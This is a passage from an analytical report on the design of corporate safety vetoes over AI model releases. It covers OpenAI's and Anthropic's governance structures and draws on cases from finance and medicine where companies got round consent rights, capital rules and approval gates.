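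Neither team approved launches. The Preparedness team was closer to the veto, because it assessed catastrophic risks and its findings fed into the reviews. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed that report and then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and explained that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

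The two sides largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Brockman defended the change as bringing "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Specialists who work alongside developers may well notice problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to delay a launch that their closest colleagues have spent a year on.

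Constantin objects that no single team now assesses all of a model's risks together. Suppose a model falls just short of the High threshold in both cybersecurity and biology. Each specialist can truthfully report that the model passed. Only someone who reads both reports will ask whether the model could steal data from a laboratory and then help a user exploit that data. Jain is in a position to ask, although she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

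*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, says OpenAI dissolved the team just before the Hugging Face breach. By the Financial Times' dates, this happened afterwards, so the reorganisation can't have caused the breach. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Jain explained why, which is some evidence that the new arrangement can stop a launch.

### Two boards with nearly the same directors

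Because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation, they are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. Separate boards could indeed deadlock, or one could withhold information from the other.

The California memorandum's mission-only rule may not cover appointments to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because choosing its members is arguably not a safety question. Yet that choice may matter more than any single launch. A director who would never vote to release a dangerous model might still prefer colleagues who rarely cause delays.

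On 9 September 2026, OpenAI named Paul Christiano as the second nonprofit-only director that the memorandum required. This was seven weeks before the one-year deadline and after Not For Private Gain had written its critical report. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI evaluation for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He keeps his government post but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

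*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, though barely. The wording leaves some doubt. Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), and OpenAI's page said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board. Both suggest that an existing director would leave the PBC's board. OpenAI instead added a new person, Christiano, who qualifies if "current" means current at the deadline.

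At the restructuring, one of the nonprofit's eight directors had no seat on the PBC's board. Taking another director off the PBC's board would have made it two of eight, or 25 per cent. OpenAI instead added two directors to both boards in July and then added Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone, which made it two of eleven, or 18 per cent. The SSC may have changed more. It had four members when OpenAI made it independent in September 2024, and if all four remain, two of its five members now answer only to the nonprofit.

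The memorandum gives those two little protection. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't specify how long he will serve. It sets no terms of office for SSC members, no grounds for removing them, and no minimum size or quorum. The nonprofit must tell California in advance about a material change to the committee's authority, but not about a change of members. The nonprofit's bylaws or the unpublished 2024 resolution may fill some of these gaps.

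Management could also shrink the SSC's remit by reading "safety and security" more narrowly. Fewer decisions would then need the committee's approval, and OpenAI could argue that the committee's authority hadn't changed. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is an outside body whose members have no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising in stages to a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust doesn't approve models, so it has no safety veto, but it can choose directors who would take safety seriously. Its choices have included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

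Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of its stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. The announcement gave no percentages. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, and it is reasonable to want a way out if it goes wrong, for example if the trustees became incompetent or started to pursue a private cause.

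If the threshold were 80 per cent, and founders and staff held half the votes and outside investors the other half, neither group could change the Trust alone. In ordinary times the two might not agree. But at OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff and the largest investor wanted Altman back. A similar alliance at Anthropic might reach 80 per cent within days, though it would at least have to hold a formal vote.

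### Ordinary turnover or capture

People leave committees because they change jobs, fall ill or reach the end of a term. Two of the Trust's first five trustees left within a year of its announcement, and ordinary turnover is enough to explain this without assuming capture. One of them, Christiano, went to work for the government.

Suppose five committee members serve three-year terms that end at random times. Each has a one-in-twelve chance of finishing a term in a given quarter, so the chance that at least one leaves that quarter is about 35 per cent. A single departure soon after a dispute is therefore weak evidence that management arranged it. The chance of two or more departures is about 6 per cent, and if those members had just voted against a launch, the company should have to explain why they left.

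The replacements are often more informative than the departures. OpenAI's recent appointments are mixed. When David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, Taylor gave a commercial reason, saying their experience would be "invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses", according to the OpenAI Foundation. Both run companies that buy from OpenAI. Christiano, by contrast, wrote on the day of his appointment that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three.

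A board that wanted a compliant committee would have been unlikely to pick him. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment was a publicity move after the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but it makes no difference to how he votes. He is still only one member, however. He wrote that his joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

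### Safeguards on membership

Fixed terms protect members from dismissal after an unpopular vote, and staggering the terms slows a takeover. If no more than two of five seats come up in any year, a board needs at least two rounds of appointments to replace a majority. But management can wait for a fixed term to end, so a member whose term ends during a review of a model should stay until the committee has decided on it.

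Fixed terms give members little protection if the board can remove them early. The rules could allow removal only for cause, such as serious misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest, and not for disagreement over a launch. Somebody other than the board or management should decide whether there is cause. At OpenAI, the protection would also have to cover the member's seat on the nonprofit's board, because the SSC is a committee of that board. These rules would not have kept Toner and McCauley on the board, because both agreed to leave, and no tenure rule can stop employees from quitting.

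An outside body, a university or a state official could appoint some of the committee's members, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does with directors. Outsiders may choose people who know less about the technology, and a government that buys the company's models has an interest in getting them quickly. Letting an outsider fill two of five seats would limit the damage from a bad choice and still prevent management from choosing every member.

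An ordinary quorum didn't stop the launch in the example at the start of this section, because three members were enough to meet it. A stricter rule would require three votes in favour however many seats are empty. With only two votes, the launch would then fail, and management would have a strong reason to fill the vacancies. The stricter rule would also let one stubborn member of the remaining three block everything, so the rules should set a deadline for new appointments, perhaps 60 days. If management controls those appointments, though, it could still get round the veto by filling the seats with allies instead of leaving them empty.

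A member who resigns could be required to publish the reasons, or at least to state whether a disagreement over safety contributed. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to disclose, within four business days, when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. If OpenAI's PBC were listed, this rule would cover its directors, but not Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board.

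## What finance shows about getting round consent rights and capital rules

Finance has better records than AI, where much of the evidence about vetoes comes from disputed memories and from contracts that outsiders can't read. Investors who lose a veto often sue, and judges then publish the wording they interpreted. Bank regulators publish their rules, so economists can measure how banks responded.

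### Two mergers and one phrase

A company's charter can create preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock for dividends and in a liquidation. Preferred stockholders tend to have few votes, so they often negotiate the right to vote as a separate class on changes that would harm them, which gives them a veto. Delaware law itself gives a class its own vote on charter amendments that harm it, but not on charter changes made as part of a merger. The company doesn't need an outside partner for the merger, because it can merge with an empty subsidiary that it created the day before.

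In 1998, Avatex Corporation tried to use a merger to remove its preferred stockholders' protections. Its charter required the consent of two-thirds of its First Series Preferred stock for any "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" that would materially harm those holders' rights. On 13 April, Avatex set up a subsidiary, Xetava, and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Xetava would survive under the name Avatex, with a charter that contained none of the old protections. The preferred holders would receive about 73 per cent of the new common stock. They objected that their stock already represented all of the company's value because Avatex was in such poor financial shape.

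Avatex argued that nobody was amending the old charter, which would cease to exist, and that any harm came from the conversion of the shares. The lower court agreed, following a 1989 ruling on Warner Communications' merger with Time. In that case, the preferred holders could veto charter amendments, but the clause that gave them the veto didn't mention mergers.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision, and Chief Justice Veasey's opinion in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) relied heavily on the word "consolidation". In a consolidation, all the old companies disappear into a new one, so no old charter survives to be amended. If the veto covered only amendments to a surviving charter, as Avatex claimed, the word would have no purpose. The drafters must therefore have wanted the holders to vote on at least some deals that eliminate the old charter, and eliminating a charter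 is a form of repeal.

The court did not consider whether the merger had any business purpose beyond removing the preferred holders' rights. The holders won because their veto included the phrase "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without that phrase, they would probably have lost, however artificial the merger was. Veasey explained to future drafters what each wording covers. A veto over amendments alone doesn't cover mergers. Adding the phrase extends it to mergers that harm the holders by removing their protections. A veto over every merger is broader still.

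The charter of Juniper Financial, a credit card company, lacked the phrase. The venture capital firm Benchmark had invested $25 million in Juniper's first two series of preferred stock, and the Canadian bank CIBC later invested $145 million and took control. When Juniper needed more capital in 2002, only CIBC was willing to provide it. CIBC offered $50 million for new stock that would rank ahead of Benchmark's. The charter gave the junior preferred holders a vote before the company could authorise senior stock or materially harm their rights.

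According to Vice Chancellor Noble's opinion in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Juniper first considered amending its charter but realised that the junior holders could block this. It then arranged to merge an empty subsidiary into itself and rewrite the charter as part of the merger. The junior holders' combined stake would fall from about 29 per cent to 7 per cent, and their claim in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

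Noble refused to stop the merger one day before it was due. The clauses that Benchmark relied on didn't mention mergers, and their drafters, writing after the Avatex decision, should have known how to cover mergers. Adding the words "or otherwise" would not have been enough alone, because a Delaware court had already declined to read them as covering mergers. A neighbouring clause explicitly restricted certain mergers, which also counted against Benchmark because it suggested that the drafters had left out the others on purpose.

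Without the money from the deal, Juniper expected to fall below its regulators' capital standard by the end of July, and a liquidation would have left Benchmark with almost nothing. Benchmark replied that CIBC would probably have rescued its own investment anyway. Noble also found that Juniper did need the junior holders' vote to later issue the new stock, but that CIBC could probably waive that vote under another clause. The merger could go ahead because the phrase was missing, but Benchmark might have lost part of the case even with better wording.

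The ruling survived an appeal, and lawyers now say that investors who lose their protections this way have been "Benchmarked", as Business Law Today explains. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California contains a similar phrase, "by way of merger or otherwise".

### How J.Crew moved its brand out of lenders' reach

A loan agreement can forbid the borrower to do certain things without the lenders' consent. These restrictions usually bind the borrower and its "restricted" subsidiaries. The agreement may also allow "unrestricted" subsidiaries, which the restrictions don't cover, for example to let the borrower start a new business with separate financing. To stop the borrower from moving everything into unrestricted subsidiaries, the agreement allows investments in them only under exceptions called baskets, many of which have a dollar cap.

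At the end of 2016 the heavily indebted clothing retailer J.Crew used several baskets to move trademark rights worth about $250 million. It first transferred them to a Cayman Islands subsidiary that was restricted but hadn't guaranteed the loan. According to JD Supra, one of the baskets used for this transfer allowed $150 million of investments in such subsidiaries. The Cayman subsidiary then used another basket to pass the rights to an unrestricted subsidiary. King & Spalding's *How did they do it J. Crew* points out that the baskets didn't limit which assets J.Crew could move, so an allowance that might have covered cash for a joint venture also covered the company's most valuable property.

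J.Crew's shops kept using the brand under a licence from the unrestricted subsidiary. Torys' *The J.Crew "trap door" and its implications* (2019) describes how the company then used the trademarks to secure new notes, which it offered to holders of older unsecured notes. The original lenders lost their claim on the transferred trademarks, and previously unsecured creditors gained one.

It was unclear whether the agreement allowed this. The final basket was meant for passing on the proceeds of other investments, and it is debatable whether trademarks were "proceeds". The research firm Covenant Review also asked whether several steps could justify a transfer that would have been too large for the baskets in one step. J.Crew asked a New York court to rule on the transfer, and one hedge fund president saw support for both broad and narrow readings, according to PacerMonitor's *J. Crew Asks N.Y.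 Court to Rule on Multistep Intellectual Property Transfer*. Torys says the "proceeds" question was never litigated.

Lenders responded with clauses known as J.Crew blockers. Shearman & Sterling's *Leveraged Finance Academy* (2023) describes two main kinds. One forbids the borrower to transfer important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. The other forbids it to reclassify as unrestricted a subsidiary that owns such property. A lender needs both, because a borrower barred only from transferring the property could still reclassify the subsidiary that owns it, and the agreement's restrictions would no longer cover either.

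Wertman's *When half a defense is no defense at all* (May 2025) reported that 24 per cent of deals restricted transfers, 23 per cent restricted reclassification and only 12 per cent did both, so about 65 per cent had neither restriction more than eight years after J.Crew's transfer. Some lenders may have accepted the risk in return for better terms, or lent to companies without a valuable brand. But Orrick's *A “Trap Door” Intact* (2020) found that most of the blockers lenders did obtain stopped J.Crew's particular steps and left the wider problem. Octus, which rates these clauses, calls a blocker "bad" if it protects only intellectual property, even when it has no other major defect, because a borrower can move other assets instead.

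### Bank assets in off-balance-sheet vehicles

Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital is expensive, and a bank doesn't need it for a loan it has sold if it no longer bears the loan's risk. This gave banks a reason to make assets look sold.

Before 2007, large banks set up conduits, separate legal entities that bought long-term assets such as mortgage securities. The conduits funded these purchases by selling outside investors commercial paper, short-term debt that often ran for 30 days or less. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that this debt grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Investors considered it safe because the banks guaranteed it.

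The capital a bank needed depended on the type of guarantee it gave. A credit guarantee promised to repay investors even if the conduit's assets defaulted, and it required as much capital as owning the assets. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only the risk that investors would stop renewing the paper, and US regulators at first required no capital for it. Banks therefore wrote liquidity guarantees that defined default so narrowly that an asset would almost never meet the definition before the paper matured. In practice, these guarantees covered nearly all of the credit risk as well.

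American regulators had a chance to end this after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. Accounting rules introduced in 2003 required banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. But in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently excluded these assets from risk-based capital calculations and set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal level. A bank that would normally have needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of assets now needed $800,000.

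Investors stopped renewing the paper in August 2007, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. Citigroup had $93 billion in conduits at the start of 2007, slightly more than its core capital.

The researchers accept that some guarantees could serve an honest purpose, because a bank that will bear the losses has a reason to choose good assets, but they doubt that this explains a design in which investors bore almost no risk. Banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more paper with the guarantees that saved no capital. Spain and Portugal didn't allow liquidity guarantees to reduce a bank's capital requirement, and banks based there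 sponsored no conduits. A comparison of a few countries can't exclude other explanations, but together with the pattern among individual banks it makes a strong case that saving capital was an important motive. US regulators withdrew the 2004 exclusion in January 2010.

### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed rules on American swaps trading and extended them to business abroad with a "direct and significant connection" to US commerce. In July 2013 the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issued guidance that applied many of the rules to foreign affiliates if an American parent guaranteed their swaps. At the time, nearly all the banks' swaps had such a guarantee.

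The banks removed the guarantee. About a month after the guidance, the industry's trade association supplied standard wording that let a bank do this by ticking a box, according to a critical account from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, reported an estimate that the five largest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. American banks' monthly trading in one large market for euro interest rate swaps appeared to fall from over $1 trillion to $125 billion, but they were still trading through London affiliates that the data counted as European.

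The banks said they had followed the law and the CFTC's stated policy. Some executives said that European trading venues were turning away American banks to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave. A banking lobby group told its members that dropping guarantees reduced the risk to the US financial system and that regulators should encourage it. Dropping guarantees does reduce that risk if the parent would really let its affiliate fail. But by Levinson's account, the terms clients got hardly changed, which suggests that many expected the parent to pay anyway. Others may have had no choice, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

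The 2013 guidance had included an anti-avoidance principle that defined a guarantee by "the substance, rather than the form" of an arrangement, as quoted in Berkovitz's 2020 *Dissenting Statement*. The guidance also covered "conduit affiliates", foreign companies that trade with outsiders and pass the risk back to an American parent through a second swap. But the banks relied on a footnote that seemed to limit guarantees to explicit promises of support.

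American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* reported that the CFTC asked the five banks for more information. In 2016 the CFTC adopted a rule on collateral for certain swaps that also dealt with foreign subsidiaries included in an American parent's accounts. A company can't leave this category by deleting a word from a contract. An October 2016 proposal would have applied the same idea to the rules on who must register as a swap dealer, but the CFTC never adopted it, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

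In July 2020 the CFTC instead narrowed its rules by three votes to two. For dealer registration and related duties, an arrangement now counts as a guarantee only if the other party has a legal right to collect from the guarantor, and the conduit category no longer applies. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that it was time for finality after seven years of guidance and a "patchwork" of staff letters (*Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert*). Dan Berkovitz, who voted against, called removing the conduit category "an invitation to abuse". The CFTC added a category for large foreign subsidiaries but conceded that it would include "few, if any" companies.

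Most recently, in December 2025, a staff letter (CFTC (2025)) allowed firms to use the 2020 definitions for the remaining swap rules too, including those on central clearing and public reporting. Three trade associations had requested this, complaining that three sets of definitions caused confusion and paperwork. Lofchie notes in *CFTC Grants Relief on Cross-Border "U.S. Person" Definition for Swap Dealers* that the letter binds only the staff divisions that issued it, not the Commission. The letter applies until the CFTC writes new rules, which it doesn't appear to have done. For now, a bank can get out of many of these rules by removing the guarantee.

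### The Volcker Rule's anti-evasion provision

The Volcker Rule, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, bans banks from trading for their own profit but lets them trade to serve customers or reduce risks. A bank could misuse these exceptions by describing a speculative trade as a hedge, so Congress told regulators to order a bank to stop any activity that "functions as an evasion" of the ban, including the abuse of a permitted activity. The regulator has to give the bank notice and a hearing first, but doesn't have to prove that the bank intended to escape the rule. By contrast, the CFTC's rule against using activities abroad to evade swap regulation applies to those who do so "willfully".

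Regulators appear to have issued no public order based on the Volcker provision. The best-known penalty under the rule is the $19.7 million that Deutsche Bank paid in 2017, but the Federal Reserve imposed it for an inadequate compliance programme, not for evasion. The provision may have deterred banks, or examiners may have used it privately, since bank supervision is largely confidential. It may also be too vague for regulators to risk using in a contested case. The lack of orders fits all three explanations, so the provision is poor evidence that such wording works, though it is still a useful model for drafters.

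### Lessons for AI vetoes

The Delaware cases are relevant to any safety veto that depends on a contract. If a committee can block a "release" and the company reaches the public by a route the contract doesn't mention, a judge may decline to extend the veto to that route. The comparison is inexact because Delaware courts are especially reluctant to presume rights for preferred stock. They might read an agreement between a nonprofit and its own subsidiary more broadly.

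The J.Crew case shows why a committee should examine its exceptions together. Suppose the committee lets management share any model with an affiliate for research, and separately lets the affiliate launch products based on technology it already has. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they would let the affiliate release an unreviewed model to the public.

A committee can learn from the conduits and swaps to ask who still bears the risk. A bank that moved assets into a conduit but promised to cover the losses had reduced its risk very little. Similarly, if an AI developer calls a launch its partner's but runs the model on its own servers and collects most of the revenue, the committee should treat the launch as the developer's own.

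Other lessons from finance don't transfer well, because the people who lose a financial veto can usually defend themselves. Benchmark sued and got a ruling before the merger. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of a board, not a legal entity, so it probably couldn't sue in its own name. The nonprofit could enforce its contract with the public benefit corporation, but the two boards largely overlap. Members of the public, who would suffer from a dangerous launch, aren't parties to the contract.

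Investors and lenders can also estimate their losses in money, as Benchmark did. If a company launches a model without approval and nothing goes wrong, the committee has lost only its vote. That loss might justify an injunction, since Noble accepted that denying stockholders a vote causes irreparable harm in itself. But when he compared the hardship on each side, he found that Juniper's need for capital outweighed Benchmark's lost vote. An AI company could show its hardship with contracts and sales forecasts, while the nonprofit would have only a disputed estimate of a rare disaster.

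A lender that can't get a J.Crew blocker can charge more interest or refuse the loan, and one that suffers a loss can demand better wording next time. The public can't charge an AI company for the risk of a weak veto, and after a catastrophe there might be no useful chance to improve the contract. This makes safety vetoes less like loan contracts and more like the rules on bank capital and swaps, where outsiders bear much of the danger and the companies have the strongest reason to lobby. Regulators themselves gave banks some of the leeway they wanted, on capital in 2004 and on swaps in 2020.

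One remedy is to let an outsider enforce the arrangement. In *Too Big to Fail*, Greenberger (2019) argues that state attorneys general can sue over the swap rules on behalf of their citizens when the federal regulator doesn't act. California's attorney general has a comparable role at OpenAI, because the state can enforce its memorandum without proving that a launch has cost anyone money.

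## What medicine shows about getting round an approval gate

Unlike in finance, where the people who lost a veto usually had to sue, in medicine a government agency holds the veto. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the riskiest medical devices need approval too. The company must support its application with human trials, and an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, must clear each trial first. The board checks that the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and that volunteers get an honest explanation of them.

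Drug trials grow in phases. Phase 1 typically gives a drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests for side effects and signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 people. Phase 4 follows approval and checks for harms too rare or slow to show up earlier. Before phase 1, the company sends its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. If the agency doesn't answer, the trial may start, but the company can't sell the drug without the FDA's explicit approval.

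The first three phases of clinical trials meet most of the criteria for a genuine staged release, and they stop products, since about nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market. Phase 4 is easier to misuse because the drug is already on sale.

### Trials that worked as marketing

A seeding trial looks like research, but its main aim is to get doctors used to prescribing a drug. The company recruits many doctors and asks each to enrol a few patients. This gets past the ethics board, which can't weigh the risks to patients against the value of the research if the company misdescribes what the research is for. The company usually isn't evading the FDA's veto over sales, because the drug already has approval.

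In 1999 Merck began a trial called ADVANTAGE, which compared its new painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in more than 5,500 patients at 600 sites. Over three months, 5.9 per cent of the patients on Vioxx stopped taking it, compared with 8.1 per cent of those on naproxen. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, used Merck's internal documents to argue that its marketing division had designed the trial and handled the data. According to NEJM Clinician, they also found that Merck had hidden this from patients, doctors and ethics boards, and had tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed Vioxx. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that marketing and sales staff had nominated the doctors. One employee wrote that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents".

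Merck denied that the trial was a seeding study. *Bad seed?* (2008) sets out the defence given by Jonathan Edelman of Merck Research Laboratories. He said that when Merck conceived the trial in 1998, nobody knew whether patients in ordinary practices would tolerate Vioxx better than naproxen. He added that a scientific department had designed and run the trial, and that the employee who called it a seeding study worked in public affairs and didn't understand the term. Merck also pointed out that the critics had been paid consultants to people suing the company. They had picked about 100 relevant documents from a database of roughly a million.

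Edelman was right about one of the supposed clues. Critics considered Merck's planned six patients per doctor suspiciously few, but the final figure was over nine. He was less convincing about a memo in which Merck's head of research called the trial "intellectually redundant". Edelman said this referred to its cardiovascular results, but the phrase reads more naturally as a criticism of the trial's research question. Hill accepts that the science was sound, and Edelman accepts that the trial had a marketing purpose. The important question for a veto is whether the ethics boards would have approved the trial if they had known about that purpose. The risk to patients was real, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes.

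The evidence against STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug Neurontin, is stronger. The drug's maker, Parke-Davis, now part of Pfizer, recruited 772 doctors, many with little or no research experience, and limited each to about four patients. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* summarises an analysis of the company's documents, again by consultants in litigation against the company. Sales representatives recorded patient data and promoted Neurontin during appointments. The trial had no control group, but to measure its effect on sales, the marketing department compared participating doctors with neurologists who hadn't taken part. It recorded a 38 per cent rise in Neurontin prescriptions after doctors attended an introductory briefing. Pfizer responded to the analysis by saying that Neurontin had treated millions of patients safely and effectively, which doesn't address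 how Parke-Davis ran the trial.

Eleven of the more than 2,700 patients in STEPS died and 73 had serious adverse events, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. STEPS had no control group, so these figures can't show whether the drug caused the deaths or adverse events.

One ethics board twice refused the STEPS trial because its entry criteria and outcome measures were too vague to support any scientific conclusion. But the board's veto covered only its own medical centre, and the trial went ahead elsewhere.

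Litigation exposed both trials, but the analysis of ADVANTAGE appeared nine years after the trial began, and the analysis of STEPS 15 years after. Since 2007, American law has required companies to register many trials within 21 days of starting them and to post the results, usually within a year of finishing. This lets researchers look for suspicious trials without a lawsuit. Sukhun Kang, who studies the drug industry, and his team screened about 34,400 industry-funded trials and found 204, or 0.6 per cent, with features typical of seeding. In *Clinical Trials Were Used as Marketing Ploys for Gabapentin and Other Drugs*, Kang warns that these features don't prove intent, since a trial may have few patients per site because recruitment was hard. The true number could also be higher, because a register doesn't record why a company chose particular doctors. Many sponsors don't post their results,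 and in 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers (Xtalks, 2026).

In *Seeding Trials*, the journal editors Sox and Rennie (2008) doubted that a board should focus on intent. A trial that answers an important open question may be worth running even if the sponsor mostly wants sales, so they suggested asking whether earlier research has already settled the question. An AI safety committee could likewise ask what a preview would teach the company that a smaller test wouldn't, without having to prove that the real motive was publicity.

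### Research kits and laboratory-developed tests

A company can sell a diagnostic kit without FDA approval if it labels the kit "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The exemption lets scientists buy materials for experiments that will never affect a patient's treatment. It also tempts companies to put the label on kits they expect hospitals to use for diagnosis.

The FDA regulates a product according to its intended use, which it judges from the company's conduct as well as the label. If sales staff pitch a "research" kit to hospital laboratories and explain how to interpret patients' results, the agency can treat it as an unapproved diagnostic device. It is harder for the agency to deal with a manufacturer that knows about such use but doesn't promote it. In a 2011 draft, the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling research kits to laboratories they knew were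 using them on patients, but it dropped this from its final guidance in 2013. Laboratories had objected that they relied on such products for tests that nobody sold in approved form.

A laboratory-developed test avoids approval in another way. One laboratory designs the test and uses it on samples that doctors send in, so the test never goes on sale. For decades the FDA said these tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its rules against them. That made sense for a hospital that devised a test for a rare disease and used it on a few dozen of its own patients, but some laboratories now run such tests for patients nationwide.

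A manufacturer and a laboratory can also combine the two exemptions. The manufacturer sells research kits to the laboratory, which uses them to build its own test and sells the results to doctors. Patients then depend on a product that the FDA hasn't reviewed at either step. J.Crew similarly combined several permissions to make a transfer that none of them allowed alone.

The blood-testing company Theranos ran most of its tests as laboratory-developed tests, a lawful route, and said it was also voluntarily seeking FDA clearance. In 2016, after inspectors from another agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), found serious problems in its laboratory, Theranos voided two years of results from its own testing machines. Patients and doctors had already relied on those results.

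In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end its lenient policy in five stages over four years. On 31 March 2025, weeks before the first stage was due, a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule. The court relied mainly on a 1988 law in which Congress gave oversight of laboratory testing to CMS (Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule*, 2025). The trade association that won the case had argued that testing is a professional service, not a device (ACLA's *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*). The FDA did not appeal, and removed the rule that September.

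The laboratories had not disguised anything, and CMS still inspects them, but it doesn't review each test's medical value before patients get it, which the FDA would do. The FDA had also tolerated the practice for so long that an industry had grown up around it. An AI company could similarly argue that it has never "released" its model because it sells answers and keeps the model on its own servers. A veto should therefore cover use by outsiders, as California's definition of "deploy" does.

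### Asking a second ethics board

Many companies can choose which ethics board reviews their trial. If the first board refuses, they can go to another without mentioning the refusal, a practice known as institutional review board (IRB) shopping. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, warned about this and was particularly concerned about independent boards, most of which are businesses that the sponsor pays. These boards took about 11 days on average to reach a decision, compared with 37 at the academic centres the inspectors visited. Speed is a legitimate reason to prefer independent boards, and some of them wanted a federal rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews.

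The inspector general had "heard of a few situations" in which sponsors switched boards but gave no count. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the FDA asked for comments on a possible disclosure rule and noted that nobody had called a second opinion improper in itself. The first board may have been wrong. The FDA also worried that a board might defensively reject a good trial because a famous hospital had already turned it down.

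The agency dropped the idea four years later. Most of the 55 comments it received came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and didn't consider it a significant problem. Many commenters feared extra work and delay. The FDA concluded that the practice either didn't happen or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule (FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006)). This reasoning was weak, because a board can't know that a sponsor has come from another board unless someone tells it about the earlier refusal. The FDA could have required disclosure for two years and counted the cases.

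The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later showed how much ethics boards can differ. Its staff invented a surgical device and a company to make it, then sent the same trial plan to three independent boards. Two found serious faults, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third judged the device "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously, without checking a false claim that the FDA had already cleared it. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, adds that GAO advertised a fictitious ethics board with the slogan "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a plan for a trial involving invasive surgery.

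Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, called the test an "elaborate scheme" that had needlessly harmed its business (BioWorld (2009)). It closed soon afterwards. Three boards are too few to estimate how often bad plans get through, and GAO chose these boards for their light paperwork. But even modest differences between boards make shopping around worthwhile. If each board has a one-in-five chance of approving a dangerous trial, a sponsor willing to try three has about a 49 per cent chance of getting approval.

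Sponsors now have fewer independent boards to choose from, but those boards' share of reviews of certain experimental drug research rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, according to GAO. AI developers can rarely choose between safety committees, but they choose their outside testers, so a committee that receives one favourable report should ask whether the company commissioned any others.

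### Expanded access, an exception with limits

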